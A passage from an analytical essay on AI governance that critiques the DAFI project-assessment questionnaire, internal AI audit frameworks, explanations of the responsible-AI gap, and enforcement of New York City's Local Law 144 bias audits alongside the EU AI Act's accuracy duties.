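(A KPI, or key performance indicator, is a number by which an organisation judges its results.)

With equal weights, the invented project averages about 0.60, the same as a project that scores 0.60 on every indicator. The manager sees a middling grade even though nobody can properly check the system or measure what it achieves. Different weights would change the average, but any weighted average lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another.

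The invented project is even weaker than its scores indicate, because one question, on whether the tool affects a quantitative KPI, appears under both utility and measurability. The project has full marks for utility, so its single "yes" for measurability must come from the repeated question. Without the repeat, it would score zero for measurability and average 0.52.

The repetition also skews the score. With equal weights, the KPI question makes up 13% of the total, the availability of data 3%, and whether end-users will take part in development and validation 4%. The low weight for users is odd given that Haned has argued since 2019 for putting them at the centre. Other research gives users more importance. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, the engineering professor Arvind Karunakaran traces the trouble with in-house projects to early dealings between developers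 and other employees. In Gartner's survey, leaders who had at least one success mainly credited fitting AI into existing workflows and getting full support from executives. DAFI includes questions on both.

The real weights may be more sensible. The index's website, *DAFI*, mentions an "overall weighted score" but doesn't give the weights, and Haned does not appear to have published them elsewhere. She also does not appear to have published any study of whether projects with high scores later succeed.

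None of the 22 questions deals directly with fairness or harm. The closest is about regulatory and compliance constraints, and it would reveal illegal discrimination only if someone at the company thought to check for it. Haned's own test cases include "Personalised phishing campaigns", presumably for training staff to recognise phishing, but criminals planning a real campaign could answer most of the questions just as well.

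The questionnaire would also have missed many of the failures that inspired it. A team building a COVID-19 model could truthfully have said that it had a ground truth and a validation phase, but its model might still have learned to recognise children. The answers show that a check is planned, but someone with the right expertise still has to judge whether it is any good.

### DAFI in use

Haned describes three cases in the 2024 talk. In the first, a clothing company that had already lost money on AI wanted a product to improve its customer service. One vendor's product received an A and the other two a C. Haned adds that the company discussed internally what it needed and why, and that only one vendor offered something that could have been useful. The company plausibly avoided a bad purchase, though Haned does not say in the slides whether it bought the A-rated product or how well that worked.

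The second case was a tool for succession planning, which helps a company decide who might fill senior posts. Much like the invented project, it scored high on utility and low on both measurability and verifiability, and it received a B. That grade seems generous for a tool that may influence promotions and that Haned herself considered at high risk of algorithmic bias. The questionnaire didn't prompt the people involved to debate this risk, but they rightly did, and they concluded that the company should rethink the process around the tool and assess its impact before using it.

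In the third case, a government-affiliated agency was investing in AI to prevent fraud. Its existing system scored low on verifiability, but the slides give no overall grade. The recommendation was to improve the model and invest in monitoring. A year earlier, Haned had listed "fraud detection automation" as her example of an impossible task. The agency's system may have done less than that, such as flagging files for a person to examine. Still, the questionnaire does not require an organisation to ask whether its task is possible.

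Haned concedes part of this, listing "Over-simplification of a process and data" as a limitation and saying that users should always consider the indicators alongside other business measures and practices. She quotes the chief executive of a retail company, who goes further and calls the score "Just a reflection of the progress". For this client, the "real win" was a closer look at the company's data governance and a more critical view of vendors.

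That is believable, and it makes DAFI seem more like a meeting agenda than a measuring instrument. It also means the result depends on who takes part. All three organisations had limited knowledge of AI, so they may have needed Haned to tell them what a good answer was. A manager who fills in the form alone to get a favourite project approved could easily tick "yes" throughout. Haned could find out how much the score adds by recording it at the start of each project and checking a year later which systems people still use.

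## Audits, accountability and rival explanations of the gap

Haned has said little about how to hold an organisation to account for an AI system. Accountability was the last of three research questions in her 2019 lecture, and the only one for which she presented no method. She listed questions that people affected by a system want answered, such as "Why was I rejected?", and pointed to work with colleagues on aircraft safety and forensic evidence. Four years later, she told her audience to "Conduct (internal) Audits" and monitor their AI applications. Her slides don't cover who should carry out an audit, what it should examine or what should happen when a system does badly, although an audit does little good if everyone can ignore its findings.

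### What an internal audit involves

A detailed procedure already existed. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe an audit that a company's own staff carry out before a product launches. Most of the team worked at Google, and Raji later led the work on AI functionality that Haned relies on. They illustrate the audit with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. It has five stages:

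1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and which of the company's ethics principles apply. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's social impact, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups.
2. Mapping: they record who is responsible for each part of the system, interview the staff and start a list of the ways in which it could fail. With the child abuse tool, a false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may end in a child's death.
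3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including a description of the training data and a "model card", which sets out the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. For the smile detector, these show that 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
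5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report.

In the example, the company could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, make the automatic shutter optional, and then launch. The child abuse project may stall or end.

The company's leadership makes that decision after the auditors present their findings to it and the product team. Raji and colleagues name no officer who must sign off a release, and they give the auditors no veto, although auditors can sometimes make a team write missing documents. They also set no pass mark. They expect engineers to ask how close to parity a model must come, but they leave the answer to future standards. A company could therefore complete all five stages, learn that its product fails some groups and launch it anyway. The paperwork would at least show who took part and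 what they knew.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, describes a firmer check at a healthcare analytics company, where teams must complete an ethics checklist before any model reaches production. The checklist is part of the release process, much like the company's automated tests. This prevents teams from leaving the checklist blank but may not prevent them from filling it in carelessly. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions for that reason and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. DAFI, which consists of 22 yes-or-no questions, would be better if Haned took that advice.

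Raji and colleagues observe that a system can pass the usual engineering checks and still violate a company's principles, so they want a separate ethical review. Haned worries about the opposite case, in which an organisation reviews the ethics of a system that doesn't work. An organisation could easily need both checks, but in their 2020 audit Raji and colleagues mostly assume that someone else is checking whether the system works.

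Internal auditors can inspect training data and unfinished models, while outsiders often see only a system's outputs. But internal auditors share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. The five stages also give a rejected applicant no way to appeal, though appeals were half of Haned's original question.

### Three explanations of the gap

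Haned's account is closest to the view that practitioners want to follow ethics principles but lack usable methods. There is decent support for it. One executive told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the company knew how to audit financial statements, but that fairness had no equivalent of accounting standards. A data scientist at a financial institution had a free fairness toolkit, with no guidance on when or how to use it, "So we don't". The interviewers concluded that the main barrier was the difficulty of translating abstract principles into practice, and not a lack of commitment. (Their interviewees were mostly leaders and ethics officers, who may prefer that explanation to the alternative.)

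The same interviews contain plenty of evidence for the rival view that practitioners lack authority and incentives. "We're rewarded for shipping the model," one said. Some teams couldn't slow or stop a project on ethical grounds, and one responsible AI lead said that colleagues asked for advice only after building the product. If that is the problem, a better fairness toolkit won't help much, because practitioners won't have the time or authority to act on its results.

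Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviewed research on why organisations struggle to put responsible AI into practice and identified four common barriers:

- Developers regard technology as neutral, and so don't feel responsible for its uses.
- People who notice a problem lack the power to fix it.
- Companies divide the work into so many parts that nobody understands or answers for the whole system.
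- The organisation's culture doesn't support ethical work.

The list does not include a shortage of tools. Ruster cites interviews by Widder and colleagues (2023), who found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without any checklist or set of principles, but that fear for their income, future job prospects or, in some cases, visas held them back. Ruster also cites a study of large American firms in the 1990s, most of which had adopted ethics codes but which varied greatly in whether they put them into practice. Those firms had much the same gap without the technical problems of machine learning.

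This is good evidence that better methods wouldn't be enough, but weaker evidence that methods don't matter, because noticing a problem is much easier than measuring or repairing it. The practitioners who deleted sex from a model's data had noticed the problem, but they didn't think about proxies. Ruster also favours approaches that treat AI as part of a wider social system, and a reviewer who prefers technical approaches might have drawn up a different list.

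Based on 22 expert interviews held in 2023, *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) reports that the BBC had adopted principles of transparency and explainability, but that departments interpreted and applied them differently, and it was often unclear which department was responsible for what. Commercial pressure can't easily explain this, because a public broadcaster has less reason than most companies to put profit before its principles. Nor can a lack of technical methods, since a new explanation tool would not settle which department should use it.

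American lenders are an even better test of whether the gap comes from a lack of methods or a lack of authority. Many of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied already have usable methods and a legal duty, yet the business side often refuses to accept any loss of performance. At those lenders, at least, the gap persists because no one can overrule the business side.

### Are principles useless?

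A third explanation is that the principles themselves are at fault. Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry’s ethical commitments* quotes two of its main proponents. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, argued in 2019 that principles offer few specific recommendations and "fail to address fundamental normative and political tensions" in concepts such as fairness. Luke Munn, a researcher at the University of Queensland, argued in 2022 that AI principles are meaningless because people dispute what they require, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because companies face no consequences for breaking them.

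The charge that principles are vague is correct but incomplete. A bank told to "be fair" still doesn't know whether to use statistical parity or equal opportunity, and if it wants to do nothing, it can choose whichever metric it already satisfies. One adviser told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that companies write principles to match what they already do. The charge that principles are toothless mostly repeats the authority explanation, applied to a company instead of an engineer. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who runs the auditing firm Eticas, told Computer Weekly that "you don't pay a price for being a bad player". She sells audits, so she has an interest in saying this, but her remark fits what lenders and AI leaders told other interviewers.

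Still, a principle can be useful without telling anyone exactly what to do. Raji and colleagues accept that principles are vague but propose using them as a "North Star" for auditors, who work out what each one means for the product they are auditing. Safety requires very different things of a photo booth and a child abuse screening tool, so a principle that covers both has to be fairly abstract. Published principles can also help employees challenge their employer's decisions. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Computer Weekly that Google's principles did not stop it from taking a controversial contract with the Israeli government, but that workers found them useful when they organised against the contract.

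Principles can also inform law. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to them. One of the seven, technical robustness and safety, covered accuracy, which the Act now legally requires of high-risk systems. Lawmakers might have included that duty without the guidelines, but they used them as a reference while writing binding rules, which makes it hard to call the principles "useless".

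### An experiment with an ethics code

Most of this debate rests on interviews and argument, but *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment. The code belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and applies to computing in general. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 scenarios, some adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company. About half, chosen at random, saw a summary of the code and a link to the full text, while the rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

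The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, participants had to choose between taking data home on a personal drive and staying late at work. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who saw the code would have taken the data home, compared with 6 of the 56 who didn't see it.

The study was too small to prove that ethics codes don't work, though people often cite this result as proof. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 15 percentage points. In another scenario, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the same answer, compared with 50% of those who did not. That difference may well be chance, since a gap of that size will turn up fairly often in 11 comparisons, but if a 21-point gap could be chance, the study can't rule out a modest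 effect.

The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general reminder, not whether principles have any effect. It measured what people said they would do after one reading, with no manager, training or penalty involved. McNamara and colleagues also note that several studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

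One of their side results is more encouraging. A scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. After the questionnaire, 19 students said they had recognised the story. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, while other students were significantly more willing to do so. Perhaps people learn more from a vivid case than from a list of principles, though students who follow such news may already be more cautious.

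### New York's compulsory audits

New York City has tried to enforce an AI ethics principle through Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

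The audit centres on one fairness metric, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below that and keep using the tool.

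Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although almost all of the 500 manage applications with software that often involves automation.

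The other 98% did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer who says that a recruiter gives the tool's score and the interview equal weight may not need an audit, and outsiders can't check that claim from the employer's website.

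The published audits have serious problems of their own. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of them, and Gerchick and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose that a tool selects s of the n applicants whom the auditor knows to belong to a group, and that x further applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

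s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In an invented example, one group has 45 selections among 100 known applicants, the best group has a selection rate of 50%, and another 50 applicants have no recorded group. The published impact ratio is 0.9, which looks fine. The true ratio could be as low as 0.6 if all 50 belonged to the first group and were rejected, or as high as about 1.27 if they all belonged to it and were selected. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that gives the low figure. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resemble the others, the figure was 28%.

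Even without that adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Some audits had little connection to the employer's actual hiring. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. One audit used scores from a random number generator. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence.

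The city did not make up for these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so enforcement may improve. (DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance, and it has an obvious reason to emphasise that risk.)

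New York gave employers a formula and a yearly deadline, but most still published nothing, which suggests that the lack of a usable method is not the main problem. Weak enforcement and a loose definition of which tools the law covers explain this better. Methods are still part of the problem, though. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's formula because the most selected group is the benchmark.

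Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices. The notice should tell candidates that they can request another selection process, but this helps only candidates who see the notice.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a different kind of independent audit, covering large developers of frontier AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

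### Does regulation neglect functionality?

New York's law illustrates Haned's complaint about functionality better than the AI Act, the law she was criticising. A bias audit doesn't test whether a tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would tend to do very well in the audit, because it would select every group at about the same rate. An employer could buy that tool, pass the audit and end up with worse staff.

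The AI Act is stricter, at least for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life, and providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Under Article 9, providers must test a system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds suited to its purpose and set in advance. Both duties were already in the Commission's 2021 draft, two years before Haned described functionality as an afterthought, so her complaint was wrong, or at least badly overstated, for high-risk systems.

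She could reasonably reply that an accurate model isn't necessarily useful. A model might predict very accurately which employees will resign, but that doesn't help a manager who has no budget to keep them. High accuracy also means little when it is measured against biased records, and the word "appropriate" gives the provider considerable room to decide what counts as good enough.

The complaint is strongest for systems outside the high-risk category, such as the tool that never finds the bank a new customer. The accuracy duties don't apply to that tool, and it isn't obvious that they should. The bank chose it, bears the loss and can cancel the contract, whereas a rejected job applicant had no say in which software the employer bought. Regulators have much more reason to protect the applicant, and a bank that wants to avoid wasting money can use something like DAFI.

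The accuracy duties have not been tested in practice either. They were due to apply to Annex III uses in August 2026 but, like the duty to look for bias, now start in December 2027.
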